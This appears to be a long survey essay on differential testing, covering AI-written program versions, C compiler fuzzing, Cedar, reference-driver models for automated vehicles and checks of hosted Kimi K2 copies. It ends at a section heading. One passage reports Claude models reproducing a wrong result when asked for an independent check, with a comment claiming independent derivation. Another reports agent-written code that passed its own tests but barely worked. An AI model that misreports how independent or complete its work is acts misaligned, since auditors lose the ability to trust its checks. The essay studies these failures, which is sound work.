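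Programs written by AI, like those written by people, fail on the same inputs more often than chance predicts, but the two groups tend to fail on different inputs. The 3n + 1 task, for example, asks for a property of all the whole numbers between two given numbers. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of those from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 of the inputs give the larger number first. Presumably, many people assumed that the smaller number would always come first.

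On the third task, which involves printing the prime factors of a factorial, programs from both commercial and open-weight models failed at high rates on nearly every input, while most human programs passed. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the exact output format caused the failures. If so, an auditor who compared two AI-written programs for this task could easily have seen matching output and missed a plain violation of the specification.

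In some cases the mixed pairs did better than they would have if their programs had failed independently, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows. The most extreme ratios deserve little weight, however. One mixed pool produced an improvement ratio of more than 2.9 million, which the researchers attributed to pairing unreliable AI programs with very reliable human ones. The human programs date from before people routinely used AI to write code, and people who use coding agents today may differ less from the agents than those programmers did.

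### What a second version costs now

Companies rarely used N-version programming outside safety-critical systems, largely because writing a program twice cost about twice as much. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes how far that cost has fallen. Working with Claude Code in the evenings, Jason Hickey built five versions of a drawing program in seven weeks: four native versions in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and a less complete browser version. All five share a specification of about 23,000 lines. Hickey estimates the total effort at 120 to 160 hours, and thinks one version would conventionally have taken a competent developer one to two years. There was no control group and Hickey did not track the hours, but the saving would still be large if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five.

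All five versions use the same interpreter, or ports of it, to turn an executable specification into menus and panels, so they are not independent reimplementations. Comparing them was still useful, mostly for finding gaps in the specification. When a user dragged a colour's saturation down to zero and back up, two versions lost the hue, so green came back as red. The other two native versions kept it. The specification had not covered this case, and if there had been only one version, its behaviour would have settled the question without anyone noticing. Hickey reports that a second version exposed most such gaps and that a third caught most of the rest.

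Checking was still laborious. Testing the five versions by hand took more of Hickey's remaining time than writing either the specification or the code. Checking has also been laborious in other projects. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a 239-line module three times from written records, and all three versions passed the 37 checks. The records and checks came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module.

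*RENESIS* (2026) describes a circuit-design tool whose developers keep two implementations and stop work whenever the outputs differ by even a single byte. They argue that the classic objection about correlated errors does not apply to them because they do not use voting to choose an output. They still rely on other checks, such as simulating each circuit, to catch errors that both versions share.

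Hickey's paper prompted a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, where the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications. Knight and Leveson had suggested that people who learned in similar ways make the same oversights, and Thomas thought several language models might have a similar weakness. The studies by Ron, Nogueira and Almeida support his suspicion, and none of them tested software of the size or kind that runs in a safety-critical system.

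### Keeping the reference away from the target

A reference implementation that takes little work to produce is useful only if it is complete and independent of the original. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code rebuild ten Linux utilities from their manuals, without letting the agents read or run the originals. In tests with random inputs, the new programs were typically at least as reliable as the originals, with fewer memory errors but more infinite loops.

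A program can be reliable in this sense, meaning that it doesn't crash or hang, and still not do its job. The rebuilt version of *make*, a tool that assembles large programs from their source files, passed all the tests that the agents had derived from the manual and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing by other agents. It could still build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and other real software with it, and the repairs took about another week. An auditor who had used the early version as a reference would have had to investigate a large number of differences, almost all caused by errors in the reference.

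That kind of failure is visible, which makes it less dangerous than a reference that copies the target's mistakes. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, found that current models produce such references very readily. Fabio Rovai's team compared two public catalogues of satellites and calculated seven totals, once in Python and once with database queries. The two methods agreed on all seven, but three were wrong. The largest error arose because both methods imported the same list of status codes, which rested on a misreading of one catalogue. Both reported that the catalogues disagreed on 932 objects, when the right number was about 220.

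Rovai then showed the faulty Python code to three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, and asked for a second way to calculate the total. Some prompts asked for an independent check, some forbade sharing code, and some included the catalogue's own definitions of its codes. Of 75 programs, 72 returned 932. Even when the prompt included the definitions, 29 of 30 programs returned 932, and one program that returned it had a comment saying that it derived the codes directly from the documentation.

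This study covered one task and one family of models, which could not look anything up. But every model had seen the code it was supposed to check, whereas Ron's agents had seen only the specification, a comparison function and some worked examples. More than half of the admitted versions from Ron's agents had no failures. An auditor who commissions a reference from an AI agent should withhold the target's code and judge the result's independence by what it computes, since Rovai found that new names and comments can make a copied mistake look like separate work.

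## Differential testing of C compilers and of the Cedar access-control language

The Launch Interceptor programs were written only for experiments, but comparing implementations has also exposed hundreds of bugs in software that people depend on. The best-known case is C compilers, which translate C programs into machine code. Many teams had already implemented the C standard, so researchers could compare compilers without building one. A more recent case is Cedar, a language for stating who may do what in an application. Its developers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote a second implementation to compare with the first.

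### Random programs with only one meaning

McKeeman's tests at DIGITAL checked whether a random program stayed within the C standard only after compilers had handled it differently. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a generator called Csmith that avoids generating invalid programs. Csmith writes a random program, and a script compiles it with several compilers and runs the results. Each compiled program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has a bug. With three or more compilers, the bug is probably in the one whose checksum differs from the rest.

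This reasoning works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning. The 1999 edition describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer or exceeding the largest signed integer. If a program does any of these, the standard places no requirements on the compiler. The standard also describes 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between options. For example, it may choose the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments.

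Several compilers have used this freedom to treat *x* + 1 > *x* as always true while also calculating the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. These results contradict each other, but neither violates the standard. Test programs that included such expressions would produce many differences between compilers that were not bugs.

Csmith avoids some hazards by never generating the code that causes them. For example, it never writes recursive functions, so a program cannot call itself forever. For other hazards, it analyses the program while writing it, tracking what each pointer may refer to and what each function may read or change. If a new fragment could cause undefined behaviour, Csmith discards it and tries another. It also adds run-time checks. For example, an addition that might overflow goes through a small function that tests the two numbers first.

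The C standard leaves a further 114 choices to each compiler, including the size of an integer. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic programs that did not depend on any of these choices, so they compared only compilers that made the same ones. If a specification leaves options open, an auditor could similarly group implementations by the options they use and compare them within each group.

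### Shrinking a failing program

Csmith found the most crashes with programs averaging 81 kilobytes, which is far too long for a compiler developer to search for one mistake. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) presents C-Reduce, a tool for shortening such programs. Like McKeeman's system, it keeps any change that preserves the failure, but it tries more than 50 kinds of change, such as removing a parameter from a function and from every call to it. It stops when none of them shortens the program further.

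However, shortening a program can make it invalid. Suppose a program sets *x* to 2 and returns *x* + 1, and a faulty compiler makes it return something other than 3. If the tool deletes the line that sets *x*, the program reads a variable that has no value, so its behaviour is undefined and the compilers may still disagree. On a common Linux system, the compilers GCC and Clang did return different results for the shortened program. The tool would then keep the shortened program, even though the disagreement no longer has anything to do with the original bug.

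C-Reduce therefore also runs each shortened program through a strict interpreter that reports undefined behaviour. With one such interpreter, it cut 41 programs that had exposed wrong code from a median of 55,727 bytes to 192, in a median time of seven minutes. When Regehr and colleagues relied on compiler warnings and ordinary checking tools instead, 12 of the 41 shortened programs were invalid. They thought a compiler team would start ignoring someone who sent that many false reports.

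Reduction also requires reproducible failures. The researchers had to turn off a Linux security feature that randomizes memory layout, because it made some bugs intermittent. A language model that samples its answers would cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Bugs found, and the limits of the generator

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to eleven compiler teams, at an estimated cost of less than $1,000 per bug. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the compiler framework that includes Clang. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which blocks a new release.

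Of the 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 186 were crashes, which are visible without a second compiler. The other 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, the kind of bug that comparing compilers was meant to catch.

An easier method is to compare one compiler with itself at different optimisation levels, the settings that control how much it optimises programs for speed. *GapForge* (2026) used this method on recent versions of GCC and LLVM and found twelve failures, including four cases of wrong code. But a compiler shares much of its code between settings, so this method can miss bugs in the shared code. The version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of two small numbers incorrectly at every optimisation level, so that 1 counted as greater than 255. Only a different compiler, or a person who knew the answer, could have exposed the mistake.

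The same approach works for newer languages. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 wrong-code bugs in the main compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers found 17 of them before the faulty code reached production.

Csmith eventually found few new bugs in GCC and LLVM, but other techniques went on to find many more (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr 2020). A generator tends to produce certain kinds of programs, and the bugs that survive long testing are the ones those programs cannot trigger. Livinskii and colleagues therefore wrote a new generator, YARPGen.

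Measuring code coverage, the share of the target's code that the tests execute, does not reveal this problem. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage only from 75.1% to 75.6%, yet Csmith had found many bugs that the suite missed. Whether a bug appears often depends on the combination of values with which a line runs. An auditor with black-box access cannot measure coverage anyway, and can do more by changing how the inputs are generated.

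### Why the compilers were not wrong together

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, let alone a majority of compilers agree on one. They checked failing programs by hand before reporting them, so they would have noticed if the majority was wrong, but not if every compiler made the same mistake.

The two studies counted different things, which helps explain why this looks like the opposite of the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson counted all coincident failures, while Yang and colleagues looked only for matching wrong outputs. Matches were also much more likely among the true-or-false values of the Launch Interceptor problem. A checksum has so many possible wrong values that two compilers with unrelated bugs will almost never produce the same one.

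That cannot be the whole explanation, because a shared misunderstanding would produce the same wrong checksum. Yang and colleagues suggest that such misunderstandings are rare in the parts of a compiler they were testing. Before producing machine code, a compiler translates a program into an internal form and optimizes it, and most of the bugs were in this stage. The internal forms differ greatly between compilers, so their developers solve different problems and have different opportunities to make mistakes. By contrast, the students of 1986 and the coding agents of 2026 all had to solve the same geometry problems.

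Csmith also avoids the passages of the standard that people are most likely to misread. One example is the remainder when the smallest integer is divided by −1. Arithmetic gives 0, and the 1999 standard did not explicitly make the operation undefined, but most compilers treated it as undefined. If Csmith had tested it, the compilers might well have agreed with each other while departing from the standard. Csmith also did not test functions that take a varying number of arguments, or several other rarely used features. The lack of shared faults is therefore good evidence about how compilers optimise ordinary integer code, but weak evidence about how their developers read difficult requirements.

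### A compiler written by AI agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen AI agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in usage fees. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Their compiler, about 100,000 lines long, can build the Linux kernel and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

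The agents used GCC as a reference. All sixteen had become stuck on the kernel because they kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it did not, the agents gave more files back to GCC until they had narrowed down the fault. This let different agents work on different bugs.

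The finished compiler still had many faults. According to a bug report, it produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Starting from that report, Regehr (2026), one of the creators of Csmith, ran more YARPGen programs, shortened each one that failed, and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug, with GCC and LLVM available as references. After eleven fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs. By the rule of three, its failure rate on either kind of program was then probably below 1.5 in 100,000. Codex made only one serious mistake, when a carelessly shortened program contained undefined behaviour.

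Most of the eleven bugs were unlike those in GCC and LLVM. Several came from confusing signed numbers with unsigned ones, and Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the standard closely. Comparison with established compilers exposed them easily. A second AI-written compiler might have had some of the same bugs.

The compiler had passed GCC's "torture" tests, but Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, counted 34 easily found wrong-code bugs in it. Regehr thought the agents would have avoided these bugs if they had used Csmith and YARPGen throughout.

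The comparisons also missed whole classes of fault. The C standard requires a compiler to report certain errors, such as arithmetic on a structure (a group of values) or two conflicting declarations of one name. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the new compiler accepts many programs with such errors without reporting them. Csmith and YARPGen could not reveal these violations because they generate only valid programs. An auditor needs a separate set of inputs that the target should reject.

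Another fault did not affect the output of compiled programs. The compiler contains code for an optimisation that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but Shape of Code examined the machine code and found that the optimisation never happens. The C standard does not require this optimisation, but Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler. Even with every optimisation on, the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimisation off. To detect this, a tester would have to compare something other than output, and Regehr suggests counting the instructions that each compiled program executes.

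### Cedar's executable model

No established implementation existed when AWS began developing Cedar. An application sends Cedar a request, such as "may this user create a list?", and Cedar checks it against policies that each permit or forbid something. It allows the request if at least one permitting policy applies and no forbidding policy does. A mistake could let someone see or change data they shouldn't be able to access.

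*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers guarded against such mistakes. They first wrote a model of the intended behaviour in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. The model is a specification that can be run as a program. They then proved properties of the model, for example that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one and that the order of the policies makes no difference. The production version, written in Rust for speed and convenience, has no such proofs. Instead, the developers generate millions of inputs and check that the production version and the model give the same outputs.

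The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, partly because the model has no parser, the component that reads a policy's text. Without its parser, the production code is still about seven times as long as the model, since it also contains optimisations and helpful error messages. The model's rule for combining policies takes only a few lines, so a reviewer can check it by reading. This makes the model a different kind of reference from GCC, which is about as hard to get right as any compiler a tester might compare with it.

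If a program generates users, policies and requests separately, most policies will refer to things that do not exist, and the tests will mainly exercise error-handling code. The developers' main generator therefore first creates a schema, which lists the kinds of users and objects in an imaginary application, then users and objects that fit the schema, and finally policies and requests about them. Even so, more than a third of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". Another generator, which builds more varied expressions, reduced that share to about a tenth. Each set of tests runs for six hours a day.

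### Bugs found by proof and by comparison

While writing the model and its proofs, the developers found four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them. One of these bugs could make the validator run forever. Testing found 21 more bugs, ten by comparing the production code with the model and eleven through checks that didn't need the model, such as checking that printing a policy as text and reading it back gives the same policy.

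The developers' list describes the ten differences in enough detail to show which side was at fault in some of them.

| Fault | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In the production code | 2 | Wrongly rejected some policies; mishandled certain records |
| In the model | 1 | Rejected "::", which is a valid internet address |
| Unclear: the list gives only the disagreement | 7 | Measured the length of text differently; used different names for the same function |

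The model was the official specification and had machine-checked proofs, but none of them covered which addresses it should accept, and it was wrong about "::". Many of the other differences arose because the two versions had settled a detail differently, such as how to measure the length of a piece of text. An "é" written as an "e" followed by a separate accent is one character to a reader, but two code points (the units of the Unicode standard) and three bytes in UTF-8. The production code and the model counted different units. The developers decided that the length feature would confuse users and dropped it before release.

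Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three would have shown up only on inputs that the generators had failed to produce or were very unlikely to produce. Another three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically create, and the last three were in functions that the tests did not cover. One of the nine was in the production code's check for whether a user belongs to a group, so it could have changed an access decision.

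The developers do not attribute any of the nine to a mistake shared by the model and the production code. That is encouraging, but a shared mistake would have been much harder to discover. The proofs offer some protection against shared mistakes because they do not depend on the production code. If the model had allowed a permitting policy to override a forbidding one, the proof would have failed, even if the production code had agreed with the model on every input.

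Proof and testing had played similar roles in the development of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in parts of CompCert that its developers had not proved correct, and the developers then extended the proofs to cover more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no optimisation bugs of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

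### Cedar as a limit on AI agents

AWS now uses Cedar to restrict what AI agents may do. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* announced the service on 3 March 2026. A gateway between an agent and its tools uses Cedar to check each request before the tool runs, and blocks any request that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop's agent that may grant bulk discounts only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter.

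Cedar's tests are evidence that it applies such a rule correctly, but not that the rule is what the shop wanted. Administrators can describe a rule in ordinary language and have a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS checks the result for logical errors, such as a condition that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. This check would miss a translation that set the limit at 5 items instead of 50, because that mistake isn't a logical error.

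### When a difference is easy to interpret

Both projects could run millions of tests because a computer could do nearly all the work. It could quickly generate an input, run both programs and check whether the two checksums or decisions matched exactly. The specifications were also precise enough to settle most disputes, at least after Csmith had excluded programs that the C standard gives no single meaning.

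Without these conditions, most of the reported differences can be false alarms. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes tests of XLA, a compiler that prepares machine-learning programs to run on specialised chips. At first, simple comparisons produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Some came from generated tests that included impossible calculations, such as the square root of a negative number. Others were harmless rounding differences.

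The XLA engineers found that a false-alarm rate of even 5% was enough to make compiler developers stop paying attention. They treated every false alarm as seriously as a compiler bug, and put as much work into restricting the inputs and improving the reference as into the generators. An auditor comparing systems whose outputs are harder to match should expect to divide the work similarly.

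## Reference human drivers as a standard for automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles need a looser comparison than compiler testers, who can treat any difference in output as suspicious. Two good drivers will brake at slightly different moments without either being wrong. One approach is to model a careful human driver mathematically, put the model and the vehicle into the same dangerous situation, and check whether the vehicle crashes where the model would not. The model is written to describe acceptable driving, and it can be far simpler than the system under audit.

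### The driver in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which take over driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The regulation sets exact rules for some situations and, in others, requires the system to limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

An annex offers two models of such a driver as guidance. Both can brake but not steer. They cover three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the model driver avoids a crash in simulation, the collision is preventable and the automated vehicle has to avoid it.

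For a cut-in, the models use these values:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to respond when | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The other car moves sideways on a course that could lead to a collision, and the gap is too short |
| Time to recognize the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent |

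Model 1 also brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds. It brakes fully or not at all. Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who slows down early, so it adjusts its braking to the danger.

### One cut-in, two answers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h. A car in the next lane, 18.5 m ahead and travelling at 30 km/h, starts to move sideways into the automated car's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both lanes are 3.5 m wide, and both cars are 1.8 m wide and start in the middle of their lanes. The gap closes at 8.33 m/s. The results below are calculated from the regulation's parameters.

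Model 1 does nothing until the other car has drifted 0.375 m, by which time the gap is 15.4 m. Recognizing the risk and reacting take another 1.15 seconds, which leaves 5.8 m when braking begins. The model needs 7.0 m to slow to the other car's speed, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 15 km/h, and the collision is unpreventable by this model's standard.

The driver in Model 2 recognizes the risk as soon as the other car starts to move across. After the 0.75-second delay, the driver still has 12.3 m and needs only 10.0 m, even without braking harder than 4 m/s². By this model, the collision is preventable.

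The regulation also has an exact rule for cut-ins, which applies if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The rule uses the time to collision when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The automated car must avoid the collision if that time is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the closing speed. This is the time to collision that a car needs if it starts braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. Here the threshold is 1.04 seconds. The actual time to collision is 1.07 seconds, because the gap has shrunk to 8.9 m, so the car must avoid the collision. The exact rule therefore requires something that the first model driver cannot do.

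The result depends heavily on how fast the other car moves sideways. If it had crossed at 0.5 m/s, with the same 8.9 m gap when its tyre reached that point, model 1 would have had more time to react and avoided the collision by about 5 m.

### Testing the models on real near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) found the same weakness in real traffic. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the cars' movements and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

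Model 1 braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. The median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events, all of which involved a fast sideways movement. The model responds only after the other car reaches a certain position, and its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is.

Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Braking this early could make it too strict as a standard. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that drifts slightly within its lane and, a second or two later, suddenly swerves across. A careful driver might reasonably ignore the drift and then be unable to avoid the swerve. Model 2 would already have slowed for the drift, so the crash would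 count as preventable.

Three crashes are too few to estimate how often model 1 is too lenient, and the sample included only events in which human drivers had avoided a crash. Excluding crashes probably matters little, because they made up only three of the 685 recorded cut-ins from which the researchers drew the sample. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, so they were not an unusually careful group, and a model of a competent and careful driver should have done at least as well.

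### Waymo's attentive driver

The robotaxi company Waymo built its own reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Waymo (2022) describes it as an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted, which makes it a harder standard than the average driver.

NIEON's response time also differs from that of the regulation's first model. It comes from data on people who were watching the road when a conflict began, and it depends on how quickly the danger developed. Olleja and colleagues found that the regulation's models do not account for this kind of urgency.

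*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's driving system, the Waymo Driver, in simulations of real fatal crashes. The crashes came from an earlier study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes within an autonomous vehicle*, of fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The comparison covered 16 conflicts in which another road user created the danger and the simulated driver had to respond.

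The Waymo Driver avoided 12 of the 16 collisions (75%), and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). The Waymo Driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and its result was better in all 16 conflicts. Waymo first announced the outcome in 2022, so it is weak evidence about the software in the company's cars today.

The difference in collisions avoided is only two cases. The result for injury risk is more consistent, but 16 conflicts are still a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random, finding none in which the Waymo Driver did worse than NIEON would be compatible, at the 95% level, with it doing worse in up to 17% of all such conflicts. The 16 conflicts all came from fatal crashes in one city, so they were not a random sample of what Waymo's cars meet now.

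Scanlon and colleagues distinguish two parts of safe driving, staying out of conflicts and responding well once in one, but their study tested only the second. A vehicle that often got into dangerous situations but reacted very quickly could do well on this test.

### Who built the reference

Four Waymo employees wrote the study, and Waymo had developed both the target, the Waymo Driver, and the reference, NIEON. The two were still independent in one sense, because NIEON's response times came from human drivers and not from the Waymo Driver's code or outputs. There is therefore no particular reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. But both ran on the same reconstructions of the crashes. If a reconstruction gave the other vehicle the wrong speed, both results would be wrong and comparing them would not reveal the error.

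A more serious concern is that Waymo can choose how good the reference driver is. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company adjusts the strictness of its test by changing NIEON's response time, which is similar to choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. According to the paper, Waymo bases this choice on the level of risk it considers acceptable. That is sensible, but a company that knows how its own system performs has an obvious interest in how strict the test is.

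An outside auditor could reduce this problem by fixing the reference's parameters before seeing any results, or by repeating the comparison with several response times. A target that beats the reference only at the slowest response time has passed a much weaker test than one that beats it at all of them. The auditor would still need the company to run its driving system on the chosen scenarios.

Waymo has developed a newer reference driver, ReD, with researchers at Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) announced in June that *Nature Communications* had published the work and that the company uses ReD to assess how well its system avoids crashes. Publication lets outsiders criticize the model, though Waymo still decides how to use it.

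### The global regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain that the rules take two parallel forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where regulators approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether and how to put it into national law.

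Both texts keep the competent and careful human driver as the standard, but neither requires a particular model of that driver. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe by presenting a safety case, which is a documented argument supported by simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a report on the forum's March meeting reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

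Reference driver models are optional. In May the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. A revised proposal in July, summarized in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. A manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour in another way, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not treat any of these options as better. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027. A working group on the next phase of the rules will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose changes.

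Now that each manufacturer may use its own reference driver, these models may disagree about which crashes are preventable, as Olleja and colleagues had already found for the two models in one regulation. An approval authority could run the manufacturers' reference drivers on a common set of scenarios and ask for an explanation wherever they disagree. This would be differential testing of the reference drivers, and it would not require access to the driving systems.

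### A minimum standard

A comparison with a reference driver counts a difference against the vehicle only when the vehicle does worse. The vehicle falls below the standard if it has a collision that the driver model avoids. It may also avoid a collision that the model could not, which is explicitly expected in some cases under Regulation No. 157. Most harmless differences therefore do not cause false alarms.

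Matching errors in two compilers hide a violation, but when the vehicle and the model driver both crash, the collision counts as unpreventable and so does not violate the standard. A mistake in the reference does more harm here than in compiler testing, because nobody checks a separate specification to find out which side was right. If model 1 is too slow, crashes that a careful person would have avoided will be counted as unpreventable.

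A minimum standard based on collisions also misses some bad driving. A car that brakes sharply whenever a neighbouring car drifts a little could pass, because it may never hit the vehicle ahead. Olleja and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle should generally brake neither later nor earlier than the reference. Regulators would then have to decide how much earlier is too early, which raises the problem of harmless differences again.

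Such decisions are part of writing the specification, even when they look like technical details of a model. In the cut-in described above, model 1 was 1.2 m short of avoiding the other car. It would just have avoided the collision if it had taken 1.0 seconds to recognize the risk and react, instead of 1.15. The crash would then have counted as preventable, and an automated car that crashed in the same situation would have fallen below the standard without any change to the car itself. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for model 1's values.

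## Hosted copies of a language model compared with the original

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, so an auditor can run the same weights on other software as a reference. This is a much closer reference than a simplified human driver. Comparing it with the model a company sells access to tests whether the company runs the model correctly, and whether it is running that model at all.

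Few customers can run the largest models themselves, so most rely on a host. For Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the smallest set-up for long inputs needs 16 specialised processors, according to an official guide cited in *Ventor-QTest* (2026). *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that hosts may differ in their input limits, safety filters and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits to save memory). Moonshot announced a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but K2 is still the best-documented case of hosts departing from an original.

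### Moonshot's verifier

Agents built on Kimi K2 rely on tool calls, which are structured messages that name a tool, such as a web search, and supply its inputs. Moonshot AI found that the model performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes a test the company published to help customers choose a host. The test compares each host with Moonshot's official service by sending both the same requests.

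Trigger similarity measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. It combines the share of the host's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. Schema accuracy is the share of calls whose inputs have the required format. It does not require comparison with the official service, because each request specifies the format.

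In November 2025 Moonshot AI tested hosts of K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons before it answers. The results in its *K2 Vendor Verifier* show why both measures are necessary. All 1,958 tool calls from the official service and all 1,703 from the host Fireworks were valid, so both had perfect schema accuracy, even though Fireworks' copy made 13% fewer calls. At another host, Parasail, only 87% of the calls were valid.

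The pass mark for trigger similarity is about 0.73, according to EvalScope, a toolkit that includes the test. This is lenient, because a host that made as many calls as the official service could make 27% of them on the wrong requests and still pass. But a much stricter mark might fail honest hosts, because the model samples its answers. Moonshot lists even its own faster service, Turbo, only as reaching at least 73%.

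### Why vLLM lost most of the tool calls

Many hosts use vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Moonshot's test on an earlier version of K2 served with vLLM. On 4,000 requests, the official service had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The copy on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three causes for the difference, none of them in the model's weights.

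The first problem was a missing prompt setting. Serving software uses a template that comes with the weights to turn a conversation into one continuous text that the model can process. One setting adds a marker at the end to show that the model's turn has begun. Moonshot's code accepted this setting but didn't list it by name, and vLLM passed on only listed settings as a security measure. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. The engineer found this by building the text outside vLLM and sending it in directly, which removed most of the failures.

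The second cause was an empty field. When an earlier message in the conversation contained a tool call but no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template was written for text, so it copied the list into the prompt, including the brackets.

The third was a strict parser for the model's output. Moonshot's documentation requires each tool call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", usually because the conversation contained identifiers in another system's format. When the parser found no full stop, it discarded the whole call. The parser was right to expect the documented format, but a user would still have lost a usable tool call.

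Moonshot corrected the first two problems in the files it publishes with the weights, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. In a new run, vLLM produced 1,007 valid tool calls and 318 invalid ones according to the post's table, or 971 and 316 according to its text. Either count of valid calls is more than four times the original 218. Trigger similarity reached 84%.

### What the official service added

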